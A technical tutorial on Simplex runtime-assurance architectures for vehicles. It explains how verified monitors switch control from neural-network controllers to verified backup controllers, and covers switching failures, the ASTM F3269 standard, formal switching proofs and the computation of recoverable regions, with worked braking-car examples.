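# Stress-testing the switch between learned and backup controllers in runtime assurance and Simplex architectures

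## How a Simplex system hands over control, and how the handover can fail

Runtime assurance lets unverified software control a vehicle while verified software is ready to take over. Each is a controller, a program that turns measurements such as position and speed into commands for the steering, brakes or rudder. Engineers often want to use a neural network because a network trained on data can perform better than a simpler controller, but they can rarely show that it will never do something dangerous. Runtime assurance lets them use the network without that proof by monitoring the vehicle and switching to the verified controller if the vehicle comes close to breaking a safety requirement.

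The Simplex architecture is a form of runtime assurance that switches between two complete controllers. Its safety claim depends heavily on that switch, because even a perfect backup can't keep the system safe if it takes control too late.

### The parts and one control cycle

A Simplex system has three main parts. The *learned controller* is high-performance but untrusted. The *backup controller* is simpler, and engineers have verified it. It may do no more than brake to a halt or, in an aeroplane, fly a safe circle. The *switching monitor*, also verified, selects which controller's command reaches the actuators (the motors, brakes and control surfaces that move the vehicle).

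In a simple Simplex system, a neural network drives a car towards a wall, and a backup controller can take over. Sensors measure the state, which is the car's distance to the wall and its speed. The network proposes a command, such as holding the speed, and the backup proposes full braking. A monitor checks whether the state meets a switching condition. If it does, the actuators carry out the backup's command; otherwise, they carry out the network's command unaltered. The car moves, and after a fixed interval, the *decision period* (Δ), the monitor checks again.

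Handing control to the backup is the *forward switch*, and handing it back is the *return switch*. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of return switch. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the switching condition clears. A latched system keeps the backup in control until a separate release condition holds, such as a fixed time having passed or a human operator having looked at the problem.

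Nothing in this cycle depends on how the learned controller works inside. The main attraction of the design is that engineers can retrain or replace the network without repeating the safety proof, and the proof gets no harder as the network grows. The untrusted controller can also be a person. On F-16 fighters, it is the pilot, and the backup is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which rolls the wings level and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

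### Why the monitor cannot wait for a violation

A moving vehicle needs time and room to recover, so the monitor has to switch while the vehicle still appears safe. The simplest monitor would switch only when the vehicle broke its safety requirement, so the car would not brake until it touched the wall.

The arithmetic is short. Let *d* be the distance to the wall, *v* the speed towards it and *a* the strongest braking the car can manage. Under full braking the car stops after *v*/*a* seconds and covers *v*²/(2*a*) metres on the way. It can therefore avoid the wall only if

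*v*² ≤ 2*ad*.

A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, and 100 metres to stop from twice that speed. Hobbs and colleagues give the extreme case of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which no controller can save even though it has not hit anything yet.

The *safe set* contains every state that does not break the requirement at that moment. For the car, that is every state short of the wall, at any speed. The *recoverable region* contains only the safe states from which the backup can keep the system safe from then on.

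The system's possible states can be divided into nested regions. The outermost region contains all of them, including crashes. Inside it is the safe set, and inside that is the recoverable region. In states that are within the safe set but outside the recoverable region, a crash has not happened yet, but the backup can no longer prevent it. The innermost region is where the learned controller stays in control. Its edge is the switching threshold, and the area between that edge and the edge of the recoverable region is the safety margin.

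The size of the recoverable region depends on the backup. A backup that only brakes has a smaller region than one that also steers, because a car can sometimes swerve around an obstacle that is too close to stop for. The viability kernel is the largest region that any controller could achieve within the actuators' limits. A particular backup's region may be much smaller, and engineers' estimates of that region are often smaller still, because exact regions are hard to compute for complicated vehicles.

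Hobbs and colleagues recount an incident over Arizona in May 2016 in which a monitor acted before a violation occurred. An F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS took over while the aircraft was still well clear of the terrain and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system projects the path that its own recovery manoeuvre would follow and intervenes when that path, with a buffer added, meets the terrain.

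### Four ways the handover can fail

A *late switch* is a forward switch that takes effect only after the system has left the recoverable region. It is usually caused by delay. Suppose the car above, travelling at 20 metres per second, is 26 metres from the wall when the monitor checks it. It can still stop with one metre to spare. If the next check comes a tenth of a second later, the car is 24 metres away and can no longer stop in time. Slow sensors, computation and brakes also reduce the distance left for stopping, so the threshold has to be far enough inside the recoverable region to allow for all these delays.

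The monitor can also switch on schedule and still hand over a state from which the backup cannot recover, much as a driver on an icy road can brake at the usual distance and fail to stop in time. This happens when the calculated recoverable region is wrong, either because the real vehicle brakes worse than its model or because the backup was never good enough for the situation. As with a late switch, the backup takes over outside its true recoverable region. The distinction still matters because faster checking can prevent a late switch but cannot correct an error in the calculated region.

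*Chattering* is rapid, repeated switching between the two controllers. It happens near the threshold, when the backup slows the car until the switching condition no longer holds, then the network speeds up again and the condition is met at the next check. Hobbs and colleagues mention several effects, including worn actuators, interruptions to on-board components and an unpleasant ride. A common remedy is a *hysteresis band*, a gap between the forward and return thresholds. If the backup takes over at 30 metres from an obstacle, the network might get control back only at 40.

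A handover can also fail through a *needless switch*, in which the backup takes over although the learned controller would have stayed safe. Needless switches reduce performance. A delivery drone that keeps stopping, for example, makes fewer deliveries. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a design from the aerospace company Collins that tries to reduce this loss. A neural network estimates the position of a taxiway's centreline from camera images, and the monitoring system can command normal speed, slow or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives both the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway.

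Needless switches can also damage safety if they lead people to disable the system. In a study during the development of Auto GCAS, a collision avoidance system, one pilot indicated that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off. Its developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this ranking was critical to the system's acceptance. To find out what counts as interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers then decided that an automatic recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

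That figure also shows a tradeoff between the failures. Moving the threshold closer to the edge of the recoverable region reduces needless switches but leaves less room for a delay or an error in the model.

### Switching and filtering

Simplex is one of two main families of runtime assurance. The other uses a filter, which gradually adjusts the learned controller's command instead of replacing it. In the car example, a Simplex system leaves the throttle alone until the car reaches the threshold, then brakes fully. A filter eases off the throttle as the car approaches the wall, changing the command only as much as safety requires.

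Active set invariance filtering, which Hobbs and colleagues describe, solves a small optimisation problem in each cycle. It uses a function *h* of the state that is positive inside a region the system can stay in and zero at its edge. A barrier condition on the rate of change of *h* rules out commands that would carry the system over the edge. From the remaining commands, the filter picks the one closest to the learned controller's proposed command, *u*_des, usually by minimising the distance ‖*u* − *u*_des‖, where *u* is the command sent to the actuators.

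A filter of this kind avoids chattering because its output varies smoothly. However, it needs derivatives of the system's equations and generally more computing power, while a switch can work with a threshold or a simulation of the backup manoeuvre. The two families overlap a little, since some switching systems blend the two commands near the threshold. But a true switch hands over control at a single moment, and the four failures above all arise from that handover or from repeating it.

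### From software upgrades to neural networks

The Simplex architecture is older than the current interest in neural networks. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the term to a 1998 conference paper by Danbing Seto, Bruce Krogh, Lui Sha and Alongkrit Chutinan on upgrading control systems safely while they run. An operator may want to install new control software without shutting the plant down, but cannot be certain that the new version works. If the old, trusted controller stays as a backup, the operator can try the new one on the live system. Sha described the general idea in a 2001 article as "using simplicity to control complexity". He focused on aerospace but also discussed industrial uses such as semiconductor manufacturing.

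Learned controllers revived interest in the design because they fit badly with the way the aviation industry approves software. Under its main software standard, DO-178C, a developer must show that a program meets its requirements and provide confidence that it does nothing unintended. Engineers normally do this by tracing code to requirements and checking that tests exercise all of the code. Cofer points out that nothing in a neural network's source code traces back to a design intention. A Simplex system moves the burden of proof to the monitor and the backup, so the network may still behave in unintended ways as long as this cannot affect safety.

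In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) extend this argument to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current chatbots and image systems. They propose a Simplex system as the runtime layer for cars and drones that use these models, but the paper is a research agenda, not evidence that such a layer works. Cofer (2020) asked whether engineers can actually build a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. They plainly can for a car and a wall, but the answer is much less obvious for a car in city traffic, where the monitor must first recognise what is around it.

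### What ASTM F3269 requires

The standards body ASTM International has turned the architecture into an aviation standard, F3269. The first edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered the flight behaviour of drones. The current edition, F3269-21, is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which ASTM says may also apply to manned aircraft and ground systems. ASTM lists this edition as active, and the May 2026 contents of the relevant volume include it and no newer edition (ASTM, 2026).

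The vocabulary needs some care, because the same words mean different things in different places.

| Term used here | Hobbs and colleagues | ASTM |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | Primary controller | Complex Function |
| Backup controller | Backup or safety controller | Recovery Function |
| Switching monitor | Monitor and switch | Safety Monitor and RTA Switch |
| Safe set | Constraint set | States within the Predefined Bounds |
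| Recoverable region | Safe set | Closest term: Recovery Function Coverage |

ASTM's term "Recovery Region" can also mislead. It refers to the band between the switching threshold and the outer safety bounds, and a system can be in that band even if its backup is about to fail. One of ASTM's four operating scenarios covers this case: the threshold trips, the backup takes over, and the system still leaves its bounds.

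The standard adds a fourth component, an Input Manager that checks sensor data before the monitor and the backup use it. It also requires the designer to determine the set of operating points at which the monitors can detect misbehaviour, *D*_M, and the set at which some backup can keep the system safe or recover its function, *D*_RF. Runtime assurance covers only the overlap, *D*_M ∩ *D*_RF, and the designer must keep the system within it. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped draft the 2021 edition, explain that a designer who finds a gap must add another monitor or backup, or prohibit operation there.

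ASTM F3269 sets requirements for two of the four failures and makes recommendations for the other two. To address late switches and unrecoverable states, designers "shall" quantify delays from the sensor reading through to the end of the recovery, define a threshold that keeps the system within its bounds, and prevent harmful jolts during the switch. To address chattering and false activations, they "should" prevent frequent switching and choose a threshold that keeps false alarms to a rate they specify as acceptable. Nagarajan and colleagues say that the drafting group deliberately left the implementation of the monitor, switch and backup out of scope. Designers can therefore learn from F3269 what to demonstrate about a switch, but they need other sources for the methods to demonstrate it.

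## What the proofs say about switching in time

Designers who follow F3269 must choose a threshold that keeps the vehicle within its bounds, and they need a way to show that it does. Computer scientists have proved several switching rules safe. Under each rule, the monitor computes at every check where the vehicle could be a short time later. If any of those states is one the backup could not recover from, the backup takes over immediately.

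The proofs show that, if certain assumptions hold, the system switches to the backup controller in time whatever the neural network does. Testing should start with those assumptions, because a correctly proved switch can fail only when one of them is false.

### The SOTER theorem

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) proved a theorem that covers both the switch to the backup controller and the switch back. It applies to *SOTER*, their programming framework for robots. An engineer supplies a learned controller, a backup and a safety requirement, and the compiler generates the switching monitor. They tested it on a drone that had to patrol a model city without hitting a building or running out of battery.

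The rule relies on a *reachable set*, which contains every state the system could be in within a given time. Reach(*s*, any, *t*) is the set of states that the system could reach in the next *t* seconds from state *s* under any controller at all, however badly it behaves. At each check, the monitor's action depends on the current state *s* and on which controller is in charge:

- If the learned controller is in charge, the monitor computes Reach(*s*, any, 2Δ). If that set contains a state outside *φ*_safe, the set the system must stay in, the backup takes over.
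- If the backup is in charge, the monitor returns control once the state lies inside *φ*_safer, a smaller set within *φ*_safe.

Otherwise, nothing changes. The theorem then needs three groups of conditions.

- **P1, timing.** The monitor runs every Δ, and both controllers run at least that often (P1a). Both controllers also write to the same outputs, so that either can replace the other (P1b).
- **P2, the backup.** From any state in *φ*_safe, the backup keeps the system in *φ*_safe forever (P2a). It also brings the system into *φ*_safer after some finite time and keeps it there for at least Δ (P2b).
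- **P3, the return.** From any state in *φ*_safer, no controller can take the system out of *φ*_safe within 2Δ.

If these conditions hold and the system starts in a suitable state, it never leaves *φ*_safe. The safety proof does not use P2b. P2b ensures that the learned controller eventually regains control, and P3 prevents an immediate switch back to the backup.

P2a requires the backup to be able to keep the system inside *φ*_safe, so *φ*_safe must be the recoverable region or part of it, not the whole safe set.

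The drone's battery illustrates the same point. Desai and colleagues define the battery as safe whenever its charge is above zero. Taken literally, that definition fails P2a, because a drone high in the air with 1% of its charge left may be unable to land in time. Their switching rule makes up for this. The backup, which lands the drone, takes over when

*b* − *c* < *T*,

where *b* is the current charge, *c* is the most charge that any command could use in 2Δ, and *T* is the charge needed to land from the greatest height the drone reaches. In effect, the rule protects a smaller set, in which the drone still has enough charge to land.

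### Why the monitor looks two periods ahead

The monitor needs one Δ to cover the wait until its next check and another to cover the wait until the backup runs. In SOTER, the monitor and the two controllers are separate programs that run on their own schedules. In the sample code for the drone, the learned controller runs every 10 milliseconds, the backup every 60 and the monitor every 150. When the monitor switches, the backup may not run immediately, and the actuators may keep following the learned controller's last command until it does.

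A look-ahead of only Δ would not cover this second wait. The system could pass one check, reach the edge of *φ*_safe by the next, and leave *φ*_safe before the backup issues a command.

The proof works by showing that one statement stays true at every moment. While the backup is in charge, the system is in *φ*_safe. While the learned controller is in charge, the system has at least Δ of guaranteed safe time left, meaning that no commands could take it out of *φ*_safe sooner. At each check there are four possibilities:

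1. The backup is in charge and stays in charge. By P2a, the system remains in *φ*_safe.
2. The backup returns control. The state is in *φ*_safer, so P3 guarantees 2Δ of safe time. The next check comes within Δ, so at least Δ is left at every moment until then.
3. The learned controller loses control, because the monitor has found that some commands could take the system out of *φ*_safe within 2Δ. The statement was true just before the check, so the system still has Δ of safe time. The backup runs at least once in that time, and from then on P2a keeps the system safe.
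4. The learned controller keeps control. It has passed the check, so it has 2Δ of safe time now and at least Δ until the next check.

Case 3 assumes that the backup runs at least once before the system can leave the safe set, and this assumption matters most for timing. P1a includes it as a condition, but the proof does not guarantee that a real computer will meet it. Desai and colleagues ran their programs with ordinary operating-system timers, and they attribute the crashes in their simulated flights to backups that did not run in time after the monitor had switched.

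An engineer needs to know nothing about the learned controller except which commands it can send. This makes the monitor cautious, because it must allow for the worst command even if the network would never send it. Desai and colleagues note that a designer could narrow the forecast by analysing the network's real behaviour, but would then lose the advantage of not having to verify the network.

A second theorem covers systems with several monitors. If each monitor meets the conditions and no two control the same output, all their safety requirements hold at the same time. Desai and colleagues use this result to combine protection for the drone's route planner, flight controller and battery. They leave open the harder case in which one part can switch safely only if another part switches too.

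These guarantees do not automatically apply to later software with the same name. Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020), in *SOTER on ROS*, rebuilt the framework on the Robot Operating System, a widely used toolkit for robot software. In their version, Δ is a number of waypoints, the planned positions along a route, and the monitor checks whether any of the next Δ waypoints is dangerous. This check does not cover every command that could take the robot off the planned route. In one example, three monitors share one part of the robot's software, and a fixed priority order decides which backup runs if several raise an alarm. The theorem about combined monitors requires separate outputs, so it does not cover this arrangement.

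### A worked example with a braking car

A car travels towards a wall at *v* = 20 metres per second. Its learned controller can accelerate at up to *a* = 2 metres per second squared, and its backup controller brakes at *b* = 6 metres per second squared. The monitor checks every Δ = 0.1 seconds. If the car brakes immediately, it needs *v*²/(2*b*) = 33.3 metres to stop.

The monitor has to allow for the worst that the network could do before the next check, which is to accelerate as hard as possible. In one period the car would cover *v*Δ + *a*Δ²/2 metres and reach a speed of *v* + *a*Δ, from which it would still have to stop. The monitor must therefore switch when the gap to the wall falls below

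*v*Δ + *a*Δ²/2 + (*v* + *a*Δ)²/(2*b*).

The three terms are 2.00, 0.01 and 34.00 metres, which total about 36.0 metres. SOTER's rule uses 2Δ instead of Δ, which raises the threshold to about 38.7 metres.

Suppose the monitor uses the one-period threshold and the gap at a check is just above 36.0 metres. The monitor does not switch, and the network accelerates the car. At the next check the car is 34.0 metres from the wall at 20.2 metres per second, and it needs exactly that distance to stop, so the brakes must act at that instant.

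If braking starts 0.3 seconds after the first check instead of 0.1, the car has by then covered 6.1 metres and reached 20.6 metres per second. It needs 35.4 metres to stop but has only 29.9, so it hits the wall at about 8 metres per second, or 29 kilometres per hour.

Very short delays also matter, because impact speed grows with the square root of the shortfall in braking distance. If braking starts a hundredth of a second late, the car has 27 centimetres too little room to stop and hits the wall at 1.8 metres per second.

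The two-period threshold allows braking to start up to 0.2 seconds after the last check the car passed. If braking starts at 0.3 seconds, the car hits the wall at 5.7 metres per second. The second Δ therefore protects against a delay of at most one period, but it also makes the backup take over 2.7 metres earlier.

### Barrier certificates and a one-period check

SOTER's monitor accounts for every command that the learned controller could send. The monitor in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, by Yang, Islam and colleagues, forecasts from the command the controller has sent, treating it as constant until the next check. This makes the forecast tighter. For example, if the car's network has commanded a constant speed, a one-period threshold drops from 36.0 metres to 35.3.

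The method describes the recoverable region with a *barrier certificate*, a function *B* of the state that meets these conditions:

- *B* is positive in every unsafe state.
- *B* is zero or negative in every starting state.
- *B* never increases while the backup is in control.
- A sudden change, such as a pump switching off, cannot take *B* from zero or below to a positive value.

A system under the backup's control can therefore never move from a state where *B* is zero or negative to an unsafe one. (The sign is the reverse of the function *h* used for filters, which is positive inside the region.)

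The braking car has a simple certificate, *B* = *v*² − 2*bg*, where *g* is the gap to the wall, *v* is the speed and *b* is the deceleration under full braking. If the car has gone past the wall, *g* is negative and *B* is positive. Under full braking, *v* falls at a rate of *b* and *g* shrinks at a rate of *v*, so *B* changes at a rate of −2*vb* + 2*bv* = 0. Because *B* stays constant, a car that begins braking with *B* ≤ 0 cannot pass the wall. This condition is the stopping-distance formula, *v*²/(2*b*) ≤ *g*, rearranged.

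At each check, the monitor computes two reachable sets from the current state and command. The first contains the states the system could pass through before the next check, and all of them must be safe. The second contains the states it could be in at that check, and all of them must be recoverable. If either test fails, the backup takes over. The system may leave the certified region between checks, as long as it stays safe and is certain to be back inside by the next check.

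The proof shows by induction on the monitor's checks that every state the monitor samples is recoverable. The system starts in a recoverable state. If both tests pass, it will stay safe until the next check and be recoverable then. If either test fails, the current state is still recoverable, so the backup can take over.

Yang and colleagues say that the reachability computation may take up to one full period, but their proof assumes the backup takes over as soon as the monitor samples a state that fails a test. Suppose the car passes a check with a gap just above 36.0 metres, and the next check takes the full 0.1 seconds to compute. Braking then starts 0.2 seconds after the first check, and the car hits the wall at 5.7 metres per second. A designer could avoid this by making the monitor look far enough ahead to cover the computation time as well, much as SOTER's second Δ covers the wait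 for the backup.

Yang and colleagues work through two examples. In the first, a backup controls a pump and a valve to keep a tank's water level between 0 and 11. The certificates show that the backup can recover from any level between about 0.04 and 10.97. If the learned controller fills the tank at 2 units per second and the monitor checks every half second, the level can rise by 1 between checks, so the backup must take over once the level passes 9.97.

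The tank also shows that a backup may have to start in the right mode. With the pump on, the certified range ends at level 9, while with the pump off it runs from level 3 to 10.97. The switching rule combines these ranges, so a state can count as recoverable when only one of the backup's modes can handle it. A backup that took over at level 10 and began by pumping would be outside its certified range.

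In the second example, a car must stop at or before a stop sign. Its backup controller brakes at only 0.5 units per second squared, while the learned controller may accelerate at 5 or 10, so the distance the car needs to stop depends heavily on the time between checks. The stopping-distance formula shows that a car moving at 1 unit per second needs 1 unit of road to stop. If the learned controller first accelerates at 5 for a tenth of a second, the car needs 2.4 units, including the distance covered while accelerating. If it accelerates for half a second, the car needs 13.4.

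The certificate for this car covers less than the full recoverable region. To find one, Yang and colleagues had to place the stopping point 1.3 units before the sign, which makes the backup take over earlier than it needs to. They also altered some of the model's conditions slightly to suit the software that searches for certificates. That software can make numerical errors, so they used a separate program, Z3, to verify each result. Search and verification together took less than two seconds for each example.

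These examples demonstrate the calculation but give little evidence of how a complete system would perform. Yang and colleagues applied the rule to a grid of possible states rather than running a learned controller, and both models omit disturbances such as wind or a slope.

### Cheaper rules that look one period ahead

A small on-board computer may be too slow to calculate reachable sets at every check. Designers can instead estimate the barrier function's next value from its present value and its rate of change. The learned controller keeps control only if

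*B* + Δ*B*′ + *r* ≤ 0,

where *B*′ is the fastest rate at which *B* could be rising and *r* is an upper bound on the error of this straight-line estimate.

For the car at 20 metres per second, *B* can rise at 2*v*(*a* + *b*) = 320 per second, or by 32 in one period. The error term is *a*(*a* + *b*)Δ² = 0.16. Together they give the same 36.0-metre threshold as before, and leaving out the error term would move it by only 1.3 centimetres. But the error term grows with the square of the period, so with one second between checks, leaving it out would put the threshold 1.3 metres too close to the wall.

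*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) groups this method with similar forward switching conditions that also predict one control period ahead. Such checks take very little computation, but their guarantees are only as accurate as the certificates they rely on. A certificate that covers too small a region makes the monitor switch needlessly.

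### NASA's machine-checked proof

In *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, Slagel, White and colleagues (2024) at NASA's Langley Research Center proved a general switching rule. Because a person reading a proof can overlook a missing step, they used PVS, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

They describe the system as a *hybrid program*, which combines discrete steps, such as a switch, with equations for continuous motion. In simplified form, the program repeats the following choice any number of times. If the monitoring condition *M* holds, the learned controller runs, and the monitor tests *M* again within *τ* seconds. Otherwise, the backup runs. Like Δ, *τ* sets the time between checks, but it is a maximum rather than a fixed interval.

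To use the rule, an engineer chooses a condition *G* that describes states from which the backup can recover. The engineer must then prove three things about the particular system:

1. The system starts in a safe state, and either *M* or *G* holds.
2. Every monitored run of the learned controller that begins in a safe state also ends in one, and either *M* or *G* holds at the end.
3. If the backup starts where *G* holds, the system stays safe however long the backup runs.

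PVS has verified that these three results imply safety for the whole system. In the braking example, the engineer needs to know only one thing about the learned controller, an upper limit on its acceleration.

The program includes the delay between checks but no delay after a failed check, because the backup starts as soon as the monitor finds that *M* is false. The proof by Yang and colleagues is similar in this respect, while SOTER allows up to one extra period. An engineer could add this delay by modelling the backup as a short stretch of arbitrary commands followed by braking.

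### The braking example in PVS

In Slagel and colleagues' example, a vehicle starts from rest and must stay at least a distance *D* from a wall at position *W*. The learned controller can accelerate at up to *A*, and the backup brakes at the same rate. If the vehicle accelerates at *A* for half of the available distance, *W* − *D*, it needs the other half to stop. The condition *G* therefore requires the vehicle to be no further than halfway and no faster than √(*A*(*W* − *D*)).

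Suppose the available distance is 100 metres and *A* is 1 metre per second squared. After 10 seconds, the vehicle can be at the halfway point, 50 metres along, and moving at 10 metres per second. If the monitor checks once a second, it has to switch by 40.5 metres. A vehicle at that point can be moving at 9 metres per second at most, so one second later it can have reached at most 50 metres and a speed of 10 metres per second. With ten checks a second, the threshold rises to 49.0 metres.

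The example also limits the time between checks to √((*W* − *D*)/*A*), which is the time the vehicle needs to reach halfway, or 10 seconds here. The paper sets the interval to exactly this value, while Slagel and colleagues' conference slides give it as an upper limit, which makes more sense. A monitor that checked only every 10 seconds would have its threshold at the starting line. The researchers say they discovered that they needed this limit while working on the proof.

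The printed formula for the threshold needs correcting before anyone uses it. It reads (√(*A*(*W* − *D*)) − *τ*)²/2, which subtracts a time from a speed. It gives the right answer when *A* is 1, but with *A* = 4 and one check a second it puts the threshold at 180.5 metres, far beyond the 100 metres available. The reasoning behind the example leads instead to

(√(*A*(*W* − *D*)) − *Aτ*)²/(2*A*),

which gives 32 metres. A proof assistant checks only the files that people give it, so engineers still have to check any formula they copy from a paper into a vehicle's software.

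Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, later applied the approach to drones and added rules for returning control. In one example, a drone meets another aircraft head-on, and its backup moves it sideways until the two are at least *D* apart. The manoeuvre must begin while the gap is still greater than

*D* + 2*V*(*τ* + √(2*D*/*A*)),

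where *V* is the top speed of each aircraft and *A* is the sideways acceleration. The square root is the time needed to move sideways by *D*. If *D* is 25 metres, *V* is 10 metres per second, *A* is 2 metres per second squared and the monitor checks every half second, the drone must start to move when the other aircraft is 135 metres away. With one check a second, that distance becomes 145 metres.

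In another example, an aeroplane must stay inside a circular area, and the backup turns it around when it crosses an inner boundary. The aeroplane might cross just after a check and keep going until the next one, *τ* seconds later. Slagel and colleagues therefore make the band between the inner boundary and the edge of the area wide enough for the distance flown in *τ* seconds plus twice the largest turning radius.

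A proof in PVS can show that such distances follow from the equations, but not that a real drone turns or brakes as the equations predict. Slagel and colleagues say that their work does not address the many difficulties of deploying runtime assurance in industry.

### Turning the assumptions into tests

A tester can try to break each assumption and measure what happens. The last column of the table does this for the car with the one-period threshold. In every row, the monitor has just let the network keep control at a measured speed of 20 metres per second, with a gap barely above 36.0 metres. If all the assumptions held, the car would stop just short of the wall.

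| Assumption | What the proofs require | Condition a test can create | Result for the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor keeps its period | A check at least every Δ or *τ* seconds | Overload the processor so that checks come late or not at all | One missed check: impact at 5.7 m/s |
| The backup starts in time | Within Δ of the switch in SOTER; immediately in the other two proofs | Delay the backup's first command or the response of the brakes | Braking 0.2 s late: impact at 8.1 m/s |
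| The monitor has the true state | Accurate measurements, or errors within known bounds | Add noise, a constant error or a delay to sensor readings | Speed reading 1 m/s too low: impact at 6.5 m/s |
| Commands stay within bounds | A known set of possible commands, or one known command held for the whole period | Send extreme commands, or change the command between checks | Acceleration of 3 m/s² instead of 2: impact at 2.0 m/s |
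| The vehicle matches its model | Equations that cover the real motion and any disturbances | Vary the load, slope, wind and road grip | Wet road limits braking to 5 m/s²: impact at 8.2 m/s |
| The backup is correct | It keeps the system safe from every state in its claimed region | Start it from many states near the edge of that region, in each of its modes | A fault halves the braking: impact at 14.3 m/s |

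## Where the backup can and cannot recover the system

The proofs about switching in time take the recoverable region as given, but engineers have to compute it. They look for a region that contains only recoverable states, and as many of them as possible, because including unrecoverable states can lead to a crash and leaving out recoverable ones causes needless switches.

### Ellipsoids from linear matrix inequalities

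Early Simplex designs used a *Lyapunov function*, which gives every state a number somewhat like energy. While the backup is in control, this number always falls, so a system that starts below a certain level stays below it. For a linear system with state *x* and a backup that commands *u* = *Kx*, engineers usually choose *V* = *x*ᵀ*Px*, where *K* and *P* are matrices. The states with *V* ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid.

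The matrix *P* has to make *V* fall along every path, and the ellipsoid has to fit inside all the system's limits. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) gives a simple test for the fit. The ellipsoid respects a limit of the form *a*ᵀ*x* ≤ 1 exactly when *a*ᵀ*P*⁻¹*a* ≤ 1. Engineers can write these conditions as *linear matrix inequalities*, a type of constraint that standard software solves efficiently, and use that software to search for the largest ellipsoid.

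In a simple example, a cart must stay within 1 metre of the centre of a track, and its motor can supply an acceleration of up to 1 metre per second squared in either direction. At position *x* and speed *v*, the backup commands an acceleration of −*x* − *v*. The function *V* = 1.5*x*² + *xv* + *v*² then falls at a rate of *x*² + *v*². The ellipse *V* ≤ 1.25 fits on the track, but near its edge the backup can command more acceleration than the motor can supply. Keeping the command within the motor's limit shrinks the ellipse to *V* ≤ 0.83, which has a third less area.

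This ellipse is safe, but it covers only about 44% of the states from which full braking would keep the cart on the track. For example, a cart passing the centre at 1.2 metres per second could brake fully and stop within 0.72 metres, but its *V* is 1.44, far outside the ellipse.

Software could find a better ellipse for the cart, but *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2014) gives two reasons why even the best ellipsoid is often too small. It excludes every state in which the backup would push an actuator to its limit, although the backup can often still recover from such states. Its rounded shape also cuts off corners of the true region, and this loss grows with the number of state variables. A circle fills 79% of the square around it, but a ball fills only 31% of the box around it in four dimensions and 0.25%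 in ten.

An ellipsoid can also be too large if the real system isn't linear. For an inverted pendulum, a pole balanced on a moving cart, Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the pole's angle within 0.3 radians, about 17 degrees, because the linear equations become inaccurate beyond that.

### Working backwards from a crash

Backward reachability starts from the unsafe states and finds every earlier state that leads to them under the backup. The remaining states are recoverable. For the cart under full braking, the calculation starts with the cart at rest at the end of the track and runs its motion in reverse, which traces the curve *x* + *v*²/2 = 1. A cart moving towards that end will run off the track if its state is beyond the curve.

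This method finds the region's true shape instead of fitting an ellipsoid inside it. Engineers can also include a worst-case disturbance, such as wind, by solving Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equations. But the method usually needs a grid of states, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

Bak and colleagues calculate the computing time for a related method, which simulates the backup from every point on a grid. With 100 values for each of 11 variables, the grid has 10²² points. At one microsecond per simulation, the work would take 317 million years. A year of computing would allow only about 17 values per variable, which for an angle means one about every 20 degrees.

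A coarse grid can make the region wrong as well as imprecise, because a state between two recoverable points may be unrecoverable. A sound method must add a margin for this error, which makes the region smaller. The description of the region must also fit in the on-board computer's memory. Bak and colleagues cite a nine-variable biological model for which a reachability program needed about 300 kilobytes to describe the possible states at a single time step.

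### Enlarging an ellipsoid while the system runs

Bak and colleagues combine a small ellipsoid, computed in advance, with a reachability calculation at each check. The learned controller may take the system outside the ellipsoid as long as the backup could bring it back without breaking a limit. The monitor examines only the current state, so it needs no grid or stored map of the whole region.

The calculation follows a box that contains every state the system could be in:

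1. The program starts with a box around the current state.
2. For each face of the box, it finds the fastest rate at which the system could move outward through that face.
3. It moves the faces accordingly and advances the time by a small step.
4. It repeats this until the whole box lies inside the ellipsoid, which proves that the backup can recover, or until it reaches the end of the time it was set to cover.

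The box tends to grow because it fits poorly around a set of states that rotates or bends. Smaller steps reduce the error, so the program halves the step size after each pass and repeats the calculation until its deadline. Each pass takes a limited number of steps, so engineers can bound its running time. If there is no time for a precise calculation, the monitor may fail to recognize that a state is recoverable and switch needlessly. It does not wrongly declare a state safe, as long as the engineer has supplied correct bounds on how fast the state can change.

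Bak and colleagues tested the method on a four-variable inverted pendulum with a limited motor. They divided the possible states into a grid and counted the points in each region. Their slides report an improvement of 227% over the ellipsoid, compared with 247% for the best region found by simulation. The journal article *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) describes the new region as "over twice as large", so 227% could be either the increase or the ratio. Either way, the method covered more than nine-tenths of the region found by simulation.

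The article also describes tests on ARM processors and Atmel AVR microcontrollers, small chips common in embedded devices. It presents the tests as the first real-time computation of this kind on such hardware. These results make the method plausible for small vehicles, but four variables are few compared with the 16 that the F-16 model below uses for each aircraft.

### Checking a plan instead of a region

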